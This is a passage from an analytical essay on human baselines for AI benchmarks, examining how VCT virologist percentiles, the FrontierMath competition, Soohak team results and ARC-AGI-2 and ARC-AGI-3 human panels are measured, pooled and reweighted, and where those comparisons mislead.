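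Even the past rate is uncertain, though. Six points are few, and each percentile depends on the same 36 people. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 6.7 points more of the test than the older one and passed only two more virologists. o1 then solved another 1.8 points and passed five. The comment also dates GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023, but OpenAI released it in November of that year. Small changes like these move the projected date by months or more:

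| Change to the data | SDs gained per year | Line reaches +6 SD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | May 2030 |
| Date GPT-4 Turbo to November 2023 | 1.14 | March 2029 |
| o3 beats one virologist fewer | 0.84 | November 2030 |
| o3 beats one virologist more | 1.03 | August 2029 |

The highest-scoring model in the data is o3, at about +1.6 SD, and two virologists scored above it. Any projection from there to +6 SD depends on extending the line and assuming a bell curve in a range where there are no people to check it against. This is a bigger problem than the date, and it would remain even if we knew the rate exactly.

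If a model beat all 36 virologists, we could be confident only that it was above about +1.4 SD. By the bound we used for people drawn at random, up to 8% of virologists could still be better than it. A rank of +6 SD is one in a billion, and the world doesn't have a billion virologists. If it had 100,000, the best of them would rank at +4.3 SD, so there is no +6 SD virologist to compare a model with.

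Even if we define +6 SD as a score on the test instead of a rank among people, it seems to be higher than a perfect score on VCT. The average virologist scored 22.1%, and o3, at 1.55 SDs above average, scored 43.8%. That is 14 points per SD, so +6 SD would be a score of about 106%, and a perfect score would be at +5.6. If we use Gemini 2.5 Pro's results for the conversion, a perfect score is at only +4.4. These figures are rough, since the models' scores come from the whole test and the virologists' from their own questions.

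The projection may still be broadly right. Models could become much better than every living virologist at this kind of advice by 2030, or may be already. But the results of 36 people can't show how much better. On the commenter's line, the best model of autumn 2026 would be at about +2.7 SD, and one virologist in 300 would still be ahead of it. That model would probably beat all 36, and so would one at +4 SD, so we couldn't tell from VCT's percentiles whether progress had followed the line or been twice as fast.

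The newest model in SecureBio's account is o3, from April 2025. Today's best models would probably rank higher on VCT, since the leading one scores 95% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's tests, compared with 84% for o3. To give them a percentile, someone would have to score them on each virologist's own questions.

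## Students and researchers in mathematics: FrontierMath and Soohak

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault suggest testing undergraduates and postdoctoral researchers (postdocs) on a doctoral-level mathematics benchmark. Suppose ten undergraduates score between 5% and 25% on such a benchmark, ten postdocs score between 35% and 70%, and a model scores 50%. The model scores higher than all the undergraduates and within the range of the postdocs.

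The gap between the groups also helps check the benchmark, as it does with specialists and outsiders on GPQA. If undergraduates do as well as postdocs, scores depend on something other than doctoral training, such as practice at working under time pressure. A model that beat the postdocs could still score lower than good students.

Two benchmarks come close to comparing mathematics students with researchers. Epoch AI tested undergraduates and experts on FrontierMath in 2025 but put them in the same teams. *Soohak* tested undergraduates and researchers in separate teams, and the researchers scored lower than some of the undergraduates.

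### Eight teams and 23 problems

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In early 2025 it had 300 problems in three tiers, roughly at undergraduate, graduate and research level. Nearly all are private, so outsiders can't judge how hard they are. Elliot Glazer of Epoch acknowledged that this makes improvements in models' scores harder for the public to interpret, and mentioned a competition for people as one remedy.

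Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* announced a contest for 30 March 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. About forty people took part. Participants had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for example with a PhD or a very strong undergraduate competition record. Epoch AI divided them into eight teams of four or five and gave each team 4.5 hours for 23 problems. The teams could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150.

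Seven problems were "general" and could be attempted by a smart undergraduate. The other 16 were "advanced" problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Models already had far more mathematical knowledge than any one person, so to compare reasoning, Epoch AI chose problems that needed less background or suited what the participants knew.

| | Problems solved (of 23) | Score |
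|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the teams' range | 3 | 13% |
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini-medium | 5 | 22% |
| Upper end of the teams' range | 6 | 26% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 8 | 35% |

The model was OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting. It solved about half a problem more than the average team and one fewer than the best team, so Epoch AI is right to call the model and the teams roughly level. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which could have given its model an advantage. But Google had no such access, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems in a preliminary test.

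### Were the experts any use?

Most teams were about half undergraduates and half experts, so we can't tell from their scores which half did better. Epoch AI notes in a footnote that eight of the 23 problems required no more than an undergraduate background, and that the average team solved about half of those eight. That is about four of the 4.4 problems it solved overall, so it solved almost none of the other 15. A team of strong undergraduates might have done nearly as well, but Epoch would have needed to test an all-undergraduate team to find out.

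The experts may have been poorly distributed among the teams, since none of the eight teams had specialists in all four advanced subjects. The competition also had no advanced category for analysis, a field with few specialists in Boston, so we can infer little from it about how people would do on FrontierMath's analysis problems.

The scoring rules may have lowered the teams' published percentages. An advanced problem earned two points and a general one earned one, with an extra point for the first correct answer in each subject. A team's first solution in topology was therefore worth as much as three additional general problems. Teams that wanted the prize had good reason to leave general problems unfinished and gamble on advanced ones, yet the published percentages count all problems equally. o4-mini faced no such tradeoff because it worked on each problem separately.

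The teams were also short of time. If four or five people split up the problems, 4.5 hours allowed between 47 and 59 minutes of one person's time per problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Participants who answered a survey after the competition had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini needed 5 to 20 minutes for each. More time would probably have helped the people more than the model. Epoch AI cites work on machine learning tasks in which people kept improving after AI systems levelled off.

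### Average or combined score

The 35% figure is a combined score that no single team reached. It counts a problem as solved if any of the eight teams solved it.

Combined scores rise as more teams take part. If all problems were equally hard and each of n teams independently had a chance p of solving any one of them, the expected combined score would be

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.19 and n = 8, this is 81%. The actual score was much lower because the teams mostly solved the same problems. The eight teams averaged 4.4 correct answers each, or about 35 in total, but these covered only eight different problems. On average, more than half of the teams solved each of these problems.

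Epoch AI considers the average of 19% a little too low because the teams lacked specialists. It considers the combined 35% too high because people got up to eight attempts at a problem, while the model got one. It puts human performance on the competition at 20% to 30%.

The figures in the footnote allow a rough check of that range. Six of the eight problems that needed only an undergraduate background were each solved by at least one team, as were two of the other 15. A team that solved four of the eight, which was the average, and had the right specialists to solve the two from the other 15 would have solved six problems, or 26%. The remaining gap, from 26% to 35%, comes from problems for which every team had the background, so specialists wouldn't have closed it, though more time or fewer slips might have.

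Pooling attempts raises a model's score too. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers even harder problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs, but eight different problems (17%) across both. For a fairer comparison with the teams' pooled 35%, o4-mini would need eight attempts per problem, though eight runs of one model probably differ less than eight teams of different people. The same difficulty arises when benchmark makers pool individuals' results, as ARC Prize did for ARC-AGI-2.

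### How 19% and 35% became "30–50%"

The competition had a different mix of problems from the full benchmark. Only three of its 23 problems were from Tier 2, which made up 40% of FrontierMath, and 16 were from Tier 3. To correct for this, Epoch AI calculated the score in each tier and weighted the tiers by their share of the full benchmark:

estimate = 0.2 × s1 + 0.4 × s2 + 0.4 × s3

Here s1, s2 and s3 are the shares of Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3 problems solved. The average team's score rose from 19% to about 30%, and the combined score rose from 35% to 52%. Based on these two results, Epoch says the most informative human baseline on FrontierMath is somewhere between 30% and 50%.

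We can work out how many problems were solved in each tier from the rounded percentages. Only one split across the tiers fits o4-mini's results. Since the model solved only problems that some team had also solved, only one split fits the combined score too.

| Tier | Problems in the competition | Solved by at least one team | Solved by o4-mini | Points per problem after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
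| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

After reweighting, a Tier 2 problem counts more than five times as much as a Tier 3 problem. The teams' two Tier 2 solutions contribute 27 of the 52 points in the combined score. If the teams had solved only one of those two problems, the upper end of Epoch's range would have been 38% instead of 52%.

In the reconstruction, o4-mini solved every Tier 2 and Tier 3 problem that any team solved. It fell behind the combined score only because it missed three of the four easiest problems. It had one attempt per problem, so some of those misses may have been bad luck.

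### Testing the adjustment on a model

Nobody has given the teams all 300 problems, so we can't check the 30% or the 52% directly. But o4-mini was tested on both the competition problems and the full benchmark. Epoch AI applied the same weights to o4-mini's competition results and got about 37%, while its score on the full benchmark was 19%.

This is a good test because any correction for the mix of problems should work for every solver who attempted them, human or machine. A benchmark maker who estimates what people would score on a test they haven't taken can check the method on a model that has taken it, with almost no extra work. Here the method's estimate was nearly double the model's true score, and the uncorrected 22% would have been much closer. Epoch published this result next to its estimate and wrote that it wasn't sure the adjustment was any good.

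Epoch suspects that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than most problems in those tiers, which would make the human estimates too high as well. But with so few problems, luck could also have produced much of the error. A model that can solve a fifth of all Tier 2 problems would solve at least two of a random three about one time in ten. If we treat each tier's problems as a random sample, the standard error of o4-mini's 37% is about 12 percentage points, so the true score was about 1.5 standard errors away. The unweighted 22% has a standard error of about 9 points, so although reweighting can remove a bias, it also made this estimate noisier.

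One could use the model's results to correct the human scores. o4-mini's true score was about half its reweighted score, and halving the human estimates gives about 15% for the average team and 27% for all teams combined. Scaling the original scores by 19/22 gives 16% and 30%. Both methods assume that the competition was easier than the full benchmark by the same factor for people as for the model. Epoch chose problems to suit the participants, which may have helped them more than the model, so the corrected figures may still be too high for people who face the full range of subjects in the same amount of time.

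A single model is a weak basis for a correction. Epoch could run ten models of different strengths on the 23 problems and see how well their competition scores predict their full scores. A correction that fails for most of the models is unlikely to be right for people. One that works for them might still fail for people, because no model has the same strengths and weaknesses as a team of mathematicians.

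The choice between these figures matters for wider comparisons that need a human score, such as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*. We would use the 19% and 35%, which are measurements, and report the test conditions with them. We would treat 30–50% as a guess, because nobody took the test it refers to.

### Soohak's five teams

*Soohak* comes closer to comparing undergraduates with postdocs. It recruited 25 people in five teams of five, each team with a different background, so that differences between teams might show what kind of mathematician does better on the benchmark.

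All teams worked on the same 79 problems, 30 from the hard Challenge part of the benchmark and 49 from an easier set called Calibration. They had a nominal 4.5 hours and could use the internet, programming tools and computer algebra systems, but no AI. Each person received $340. Only correct final answers counted.

| Team | Main credentials | Problems solved (of 79) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics students with olympiad experience | 1 IMO silver medal | 30 (38%) |
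| Mathematics students with IMO golds | 2 IMO golds, 1 silver | 25 (32%) |
| Computer science students with olympiad experience | 2 IMO bronzes, 7 honourable mentions | Fewer than 25 |
| Mathematics students with a programming background | Medals mainly in informatics and programming | Fewer than 25 |
| Researchers | Doctorates in mathematics or computer science | Fewer than 25 |

The ranking doesn't match the credentials. The gold medallists' team finished behind a team whose best IMO result was a silver. The researchers finished behind both, though most of them had published mathematical research.

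Suppose a benchmark maker had tested only the researchers and the students with olympiad experience, and had placed the researchers at the higher percentile. The interpolation formula we used for the two programmers would then lower a model's estimated percentile as its score rose. If only the researchers' score were available, a developer could truthfully claim that its model had beaten mathematicians with doctorates, even though a team of undergraduates was still ahead of the model.

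### Why the researchers came behind the students

The *Soohak* paper attributes the researchers' result to the test's format rather than to lower ability. The short time limit favours people trained to solve contest problems quickly, and a specialist's deep knowledge of one field helps with few of the problems. This explanation is plausible because five people with 4.5 hours have about 17 person-minutes per problem, around a third of what the FrontierMath teams had.

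The mix of problems probably contributed as well. Soohak's makers used a model to sort the problems by type, and it labelled 57% of the easier companion set, Soohak-Mini, as olympiad-style, compared with 23% of the Challenge part. If the 49 Calibration problems resemble Soohak-Mini, about 35 of the 79 problems were the kind that contest students train for. Separate scores for the 30 Challenge problems would show whether the researchers did better on the material closest to their work.

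The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* concludes that Soohak mainly measures competitive mathematics under time pressure. That is true of the 79 problems the teams attempted, but more than 60% of those were the easier ones. The benchmark's main score comes from the Challenge part, and the teams' results are a poor guide to what that part measures.

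There was only one team of each kind, so we can't separate the effect of a doctorate from the effect of these five people having a good or bad day. Conditions also varied between sessions. According to *Soohak*, people seemed more engaged when they shared a room than when they worked apart, and that difference alone could have changed the teams' ranking.

Teamwork also affected the scores. The students with olympiad experience divided up the problems and checked each other's answers. They attempted 38 problems and got 79% right. The gold medallists worked in parallel and competed with each other. They attempted 44 and got 57% right. With the other team's accuracy, they would have solved about 35 and finished first. So the ranking of these two teams may reflect how carefully they checked their work more than their mathematical ability.

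The five-problem gap between them could also be luck. Two equally good teams would end up this far apart at least one time in 16, by the calculation we used for two of the MATH students. If each team solved some problems that the other missed, as they probably did, the gap is even weaker evidence that one team is better.

The researchers' result is more informative, even with only five people, because it contradicts what most of us would have guessed. It shows that anyone who estimates percentiles from qualifications needs to know whether those qualifications help on the test. The MATH results rose steadily with contest experience, but they would not have helped predict how people with doctorates would do here. The researchers' result does not show that undergraduates are better at research-level mathematics.

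### Models against the Soohak teams

The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, solved 48 of the 79 problems (60.8%) with one attempt at each. Several other models also solved more than the strongest team, which solved 30. Together the five teams solved 40 problems (50.6%), and only Gemini 3 Pro solved more.

The strongest team accounts for most of the combined score, because the other four teams together solved only ten problems that it hadn't. Gemini 3 Pro would presumably have gained more from extra attempts, since on the full Challenge part it averaged 30.4% per attempt but solved 44.1% of the problems at least once in three tries. With a comparable number of attempts, its lead over the pooled teams would therefore be larger than 10 points.

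Time pressure, by contrast, lowers the human scores. The strongest team never attempted 41 of the 79 problems, and the gold medallists' team left out 35. The *Soohak* paper notes that people tended to avoid long problems with a lot of notation, even when they weren't especially hard, while models put similar effort into short and long questions. A score of 38% therefore reflects both how many problems the team had time for and how often it was right.

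We also can't compare the team's 79% accuracy on the problems it attempted with the model's 60.8% on the whole set, because the team chose problems it expected to solve. Soohak's makers could use the method SecureBio used for virologists and score Gemini 3 Pro on only the 38 problems the team attempted. That would show whether the model was more accurate than the team or only faster.

How the makers selected problems may also have lowered some models' scores. About two-thirds of the Challenge problems came through a submission system that admitted a problem to this part only after a panel of large open models had failed to solve it. The panel included GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, which the makers later evaluated on the benchmark. Their Challenge scores are too low for the same reason as the outsiders' score on GPQA Diamond. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't on the panel, but models often fail on the same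 problems, so the selection may have lowered its score a little too. The makers didn't filter out problems that the human teams could solve.

In the 2025 competition, the best models scored between the average team's score and the teams' combined score. On Soohak, a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, passed the combined human score. The two tests used different problems and different people, so comparing the results doesn't show how fast models improved. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3 Pro and would probably extend its lead.

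### Faulty problems and the 2025 baseline

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the whole benchmark. In Tiers 1 to 3, which supplied the competition problems, it corrected 123 problems and removed five.

If the competition problems had fatal errors at the same rate as the rest, about eight of the 23 were faulty. Most of these were probably among the 15 that no team solved, because people who reason correctly seldom arrive at a wrong answer key. If eight unsolved problems were removed, the average team would have solved 29% of the 15 left, o4-mini 33%, and the eight teams combined 53%. The two team figures happen to be close to the reweighted 30% and 52%, but they come from a different correction and describe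 the competition, not the full benchmark.

Leaving out problems that nobody solved raises every score by the same factor, so the model would still be slightly ahead of the average team. The order could change if Epoch re-marked the original answers with the corrected key, since a team may have been right where the key was wrong. This would work only for problems whose wording stayed the same, because the other 2025 answers were to different questions.

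Faulty problems may also help explain why the reweighting failed for o4-mini. If the seven Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems in the competition were sound, the model could get credit for all of them, but on the full benchmark it would lose credit wherever the answer key was wrong.

The human baseline of 30–50% was measured in 2025, on a version of the test that has since been corrected. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised models' scores and left their rankings broadly similar. Comparing a model's new score with the human baseline exaggerates the model's lead, because the people's scores didn't benefit from the corrections.

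For the strongest models, this hardly matters any more. Epoch AI's *AI in math* names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the leader on mathematics benchmarks. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026, up from a best score of about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 43 problems in this tier, two of them public, so the score means Astra solved 40 of the 41 private ones. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

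The 2025 competition had no Tier 4 problems, so there is no human score to compare with the 97.6%. Astra would almost certainly still beat teams like those of 2025 under the same conditions, since they solved at most six of 23 problems from easier tiers. No one knows how mathematicians would do on Tier 4 if they had weeks to work and a specialist for every problem.

Epoch AI has since built a benchmark from problems on a website that collects the open questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. All of the problems were open when Epoch chose them, so mathematicians' combined score on them was zero. That zero is hard to interpret because dozens of experts may have tried and failed to solve some of the problems, while others may have had almost no attention. By late October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of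 them.

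## ARC-AGI: a panel that scores 100% and people who average 60%

The eight FrontierMath teams averaged 19% and had a combined score of 35%. The gap is wider on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. People in its trials solved roughly 60% of the puzzles they tried, but the foundation's leaderboard lists a "human panel" at 100%.

Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, called the test input. In one puzzle, the solver crops the picture to a framed area, resizes the coloured shapes and fits them into holes of the same shape. About a third of the puzzles have more than one test input. People and AI systems get two tries at each test input.

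### Six figures from one set of trials

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe trials with 407 people between November 2024 and May 2025. In 515 sessions of 90 minutes, these people made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs. At least six figures for human performance have come out of the trials:

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles in the final test sets that at least two people solved |
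| 75% | Success rate per puzzle, averaged over the final puzzles |
| 66% | Success rate on attempted test inputs |
| 62% | Success rate in all 13,405 attempts, including those at puzzles ARC Prize later dropped |
| 60% | "Human panel (average)" at the launch |
| About 53% | A later estimate for the 120 puzzles used to rank models |

The 60% comes from ARC Prize's launch announcement in March (ARC Prize, 2025), which lists it in a separate row below the panel's 100%. The trials continued for two months after the announcement, which may be why the later paper reports 66%. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* page repeats the 60% as the average human score.

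The first version of *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that the average test-taker solved 66% of the tasks they attempted. The January 2026 version instead gives 66% as the share of all attempts that succeeded. These two measures can differ a lot. If one person solves 32 of 40 puzzles and another solves 4 of 10, their average score is 60%, but 72% of their attempts succeed. The faster people in the trials tended to be more accurate and probably made more attempts, so the share of successful attempts should be higher than the average person's score.

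The 53% comes from a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Its author used a chart in the paper to estimate that an average of about 4.8 people had solved each of the 120 puzzles, then divided this by the 9 or 10 people who had reportedly tried each one. The post attributes the paper's much higher 75% to the easy puzzles in the public training set.

We think the 53% is probably too low, because the figure of 9 or 10 people per puzzle looks like a miscount. It appears in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a summary of the trials that mentions 1,417 puzzles, and 13,405 attempts divided by 1,417 puzzles is 9.5. But each attempt was at a single test input, so anyone who tried both inputs of a two-input puzzle is counted twice. Dividing by the 1,848 test inputs instead gives 7.3 people per input. The chart also counts solvers per test input, and 4.8 solvers out of 7.3 people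 is 66%, which matches the paper's figure. This assumes that the 120 puzzles had as many testers as the average candidate puzzle.

### How ten people who each solve 60% score 100% together

Suppose ten people try every puzzle, and each has a 60% chance of solving any one of them, independently of the others. The chance that at least two succeed on a given puzzle is

1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n − 1)

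If ten people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two of them solve it is 99.8%. On a test of 120 such puzzles, this panel would score 100% about four times out of five, although its members would solve an average of only 72 each.

As with the FrontierMath teams, though, people tend to fail on the same puzzles, which lowers the combined score. If everyone has a 95% chance of solving each puzzle in one half of the set and a 25% chance for each puzzle in the other half, each person averages 60%, but the panel scores 88%. The panel would score 60% if all ten people solved the same puzzles.

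ARC Prize's panel avoided this problem because ARC Prize dropped every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. The paper's chart shows over 300 of these, according to the forum post. The panel's score on the remaining puzzles then had to be 100%, however hard the original puzzles were. The 100% therefore results from the rule for including puzzles and is very weak evidence of how well people do.

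Some very hard puzzles will also have passed by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, at least two succeed about 26% of the time. When such a puzzle passes, the testers' recorded success rate averages about 26%, more than double the true 11%. The same effect raised the specialists' score on GPQA Diamond, and it probably makes even the averages for the final ARC-AGI-2 puzzles a little too high.

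The older ARC-AGI-1 shows the same contrast between individual and combined scores. In an independent study, 1,729 crowd workers averaged 64% on its public evaluation set, but for 99% of the puzzles, at least one of the roughly ten workers assigned to the puzzle solved it.

ARC Prize's launch table lists the panel's scores as 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, in a row labelled "at least 2 humans". But according to the forum post, the 98% was the score of one person who tried all 100 private puzzles. Comparing the two scores would suggest that ARC-AGI-2 is slightly easier for people, although Chollet and colleagues designed it to need more thought.

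### What people gained by skipping

Participants were paid $115 to $150 for attending, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They lost nothing for a wrong answer and could move on at any time. They solved an average of 16 test inputs per session, so the bonuses may have come to $60 or $80.

Someone who wanted to earn as much as possible would have avoided the hard puzzles. A puzzle that takes two minutes and has an 80% chance of success pays $2 a minute on average, while one that takes six minutes and has a 30% chance pays 25 cents a minute.

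Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault argue that skipped puzzles inflated the 66% average. The paper counts any view of a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt, so a person who disliked the look of a puzzle and moved on within five seconds was not recorded as failing it. In their view, the 66% is a score on easy-looking puzzles, and the only truthful figure for fair average performance is "somewhere between 0 and 66%".

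But skipping can also make people look worse. Someone who gave up after ten seconds counts as failing, even if they could have solved the puzzle in five minutes. A commenter on the forum post raises this possibility and points out that a fixed 90 minutes discouraged people from giving hard puzzles their best effort.

The times in the paper suggest that people did not fail mainly because they gave up quickly. The median attempt lasted 2.3 minutes and the median success 2.2 minutes, so failed attempts typically took at least as long as successful ones. Chollet and colleagues also observed that most participants went through the puzzles in order, as instructed. That makes heavy skipping less likely, though participants could still have skipped some puzzles while keeping to the order.

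### Could the fair average be close to zero?

In the worst case for the 66% average, people would have failed every puzzle they skipped within five seconds. The fair average would then be 0.66 × (1 − k), where k is the share of puzzles they skipped.

| Share skipped within five seconds | Fair average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 59% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 85% | 10% |

People made about 26 attempts per session. For the fair average to be as low as 10%, they would have had to skip around 146 more test inputs in the same 90 minutes. This is hard to believe, especially if they mostly worked through the puzzles in order, so zero is a lower bound only because scores can't be negative.

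The 66% isn't a firm upper bound either, since some people might have solved more with a fixed set of puzzles and no reason to hurry. We guess that the fair average for these participants was between 45% and 70%. The low end would be right only if they skipped about a third of the puzzles unseen. According to the forum post, the trial data is now public, so someone could check it for signs of skipping.

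We know less about how these people compare with other adults. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page calls them members of the general public, but the forum post cites a description that seems to be of the same people and calls them STEM professionals. They also had to be free for a 90-minute paid test in San Diego, and only 70% of those who registered turned up. In the paper, performance had no clear relationship with any background factor that participants reported, including occupation and experience with mathematics or puzzles, so having too many engineers in the group may not have distorted the average much. We still can't get a percentile for all adults from these trials.

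### What the panel figure is good for

ARC Prize wants puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the panel's 100% score is its evidence that people can solve every one of them. Two people independently producing the intended answer is good evidence that a puzzle's rule can be found, because nobody fills in a whole grid correctly by chance.

Solvable puzzles aren't necessarily easy, though. A puzzle counts as solvable even if seven out of nine people can't solve it, and about a third of attempts at the final puzzles failed.

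We don't agree with Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault that the published figures are deceptive, at least as presented at launch, because the 60% was in the next row of the table. Their complaint is much stronger against a leaderboard that shows the 100% beside the scores of individual models, because a model has to solve all 120 puzzles alone to match it, while the panel needed only two successes per puzzle from any of its members.

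### When did models pass humans?

| Human figure | When a model passed it |
|---|---|
| 53% | Late 2025 |
| 60%, 66% or 75% | By February 2026, when Gemini Deep Think scored 84.6% |
| 100% | Not by July 2026, when the best score was 92.5% |

Even the first date depends on a narrow margin. The forum post says that both OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed the average human, but it gives GPT-5.2's score as 52.9%. If the average was really 66%, neither announcement that a system had passed it should have come before 2026.

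By July 2026 the best model clearly outscored the average participant, whichever average we use. It still failed about nine of the 120 puzzles, even though at least two ordinary people had solved each one. Those failures are more useful than the comparison with the average to someone who wants to know what models still can't do.

It is unclear whether any person could beat 92.5%. Each participant tried only about 33 test inputs, so none has a score on the full set, and the forum post's author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on it. Gaboriault solved the first 13 puzzles in the public evaluation set, 12 of them on his first try. By the bound we used for the programmers, solving all 13 is consistent with a true success rate as low as 79%. He is a useful reference because his result is far above the panel's average, but 13 puzzles are too few to show whether he is better or worse than the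 model.

Ambiguous puzzles can't account for most of the human failures if a model finds the intended answer 92.5% of the time. A commenter on the forum post wondered if many puzzles had several equally good answers, in which case even an ideal solver would often miss the intended one. ARC Prize acknowledges that some puzzles are ambiguous, and gives that as a reason for allowing two tries.

A model may have learned the puzzle designers' habits. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour codes in its reasoning, although nobody had told it what they were. The paper calls this strong evidence that the model was trained on a lot of ARC data. The people in the trials had a short tutorial on the interface. Models now outscore the average participant on these puzzles, but they may have had more exposure to them, so we can't conclude that they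 would do the same on a kind of puzzle equally new to models and people.

### What people did on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, makes that sort of preparation harder. It consists of 135 small games without instructions, so players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels that build on one another.

The trials took place in San Francisco under similar terms, with 90-minute sessions, a fee of $115 to $140 and $5 for each completed game. Players had one attempt at a game and had to stop after 30 minutes. The paper counts 486 participants and 2,893 attempts, where an attempt means more than 30 actions. This time ARC Prize noticed people abandoning difficult games to try more of the easy ones. It attributed this to a misunderstanding of the incentives and left those sessions out of the analysis. We think these people understood the incentives,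 because they were paid for each game they completed.

ARC Prize has published the results for the 25 public games. People played them 342 times and completed all levels 145 times (42%). All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of the twelve who played sp80 did. Both games count as solved by humans, because the rule again requires only two people to finish.

The 42% might have been higher if people had kept trying for longer. Across all the trials, the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and the median successful one 8.1, so many people seem to have given up long before they ran out of time. On the other hand, the paper says the private games, which ARC Prize uses to score models, are significantly harder than the public ones.

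### A human reference inside the score

On ARC-AGI-2, readers can ignore the panel figure and look at the models' scores alone. On ARC-AGI-3 they can't, because the score itself is a comparison with people. For each level a model completes, the score is

(h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number taken by a human reference player. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. A model that needs twice as many actions as the reference player gets 25%, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and levels the model doesn't complete score zero.

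At launch, the reference was the second-best of ten first-time players. The best player was left out as a possible outlier, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. But on at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong choice could put the lowest number of actions out of reach. The second-best player might just have guessed right, and players who guessed wrong would then lose points for bad luck.

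ARC Prize changed the rule on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The reference for each level is now the median player among those who completed it. If the number of players is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two, such as the third-best of four. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a player who beats the reference on most levels can make up for a bad one. A game's total still can't exceed 100%.

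Suppose the second-best player finishes a level in 20 actions and the median player in 28. A model that takes 28 actions scores 51% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. ARC Prize reports that the revision added only about half a point overall. The gain had to be small for the models of the time, because the best of them scored 0.5% even after the change. The choice of reference player matters much more for a model that plays about as well as people.

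The new reference is also less typical than "median human" suggests, because it excludes people who got stuck. The table shows where the reference player for the last level ranks among everyone who tried the game, assuming ARC Prize used the players in its published data.

| Game | Players | Finished | Old reference | New reference | Players who did worse than the new reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
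| r11l | 10 | 10 | 2nd | 6th | 40% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 2nd | 4th | 67% |
| re86 | 11 | 5 | 2nd | 3rd | 73% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 2nd | 2nd | 83% |

A model can match the reference on the last level of r11l and still do worse than half of the players, but to match it on sp80, a model has to do better than ten of the twelve players. When only two or three people finish a level, the reference player is the same under the old and new rules, so the revision made no difference on the hardest levels.

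### What would an average person score?

Forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's Shortform* that humans get 100% by definition and that the paper never gives people's average score. We can use the published data to put an upper limit on that average.

A player can't score more than the weighted share of the levels they completed. The game re86 has eight levels with weights from 1 to 8, totaling 36, so someone who stops after level 6 gets at most 21/36, or 58%. Of the eleven people who played it, five finished, three stopped after level 6, and three got no further than level 2. Even if all eleven were as efficient as the reference player, their average score would be at most 64%.

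The same calculation for all 25 public games also gives an upper limit of about 64%. ARC Prize lists only the ten best results for each game, so for the remaining players we assumed the best result the data allows. The true average must be lower, perhaps much lower, because anyone who needed more actions than the reference player lost points.

When the best model scored 0.5%, it didn't matter whether the average person would get 60% or 30%. That changed in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, which depend on the software that connects it to the games. With a version that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. It took fewer actions than the reference player on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Because scores are capped, the result doesn't show how far Astra outperformed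 the reference player, and a model that needed only a quarter as many actions would get almost the same score.

Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. That is well below the official reference for human performance. But Astra played private games, on which participants would probably average less than 64%, the upper limit on their average score for the public games. Astra may therefore have beaten the average participant with the standard software too.

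## METR's time horizons: measured and estimated human times

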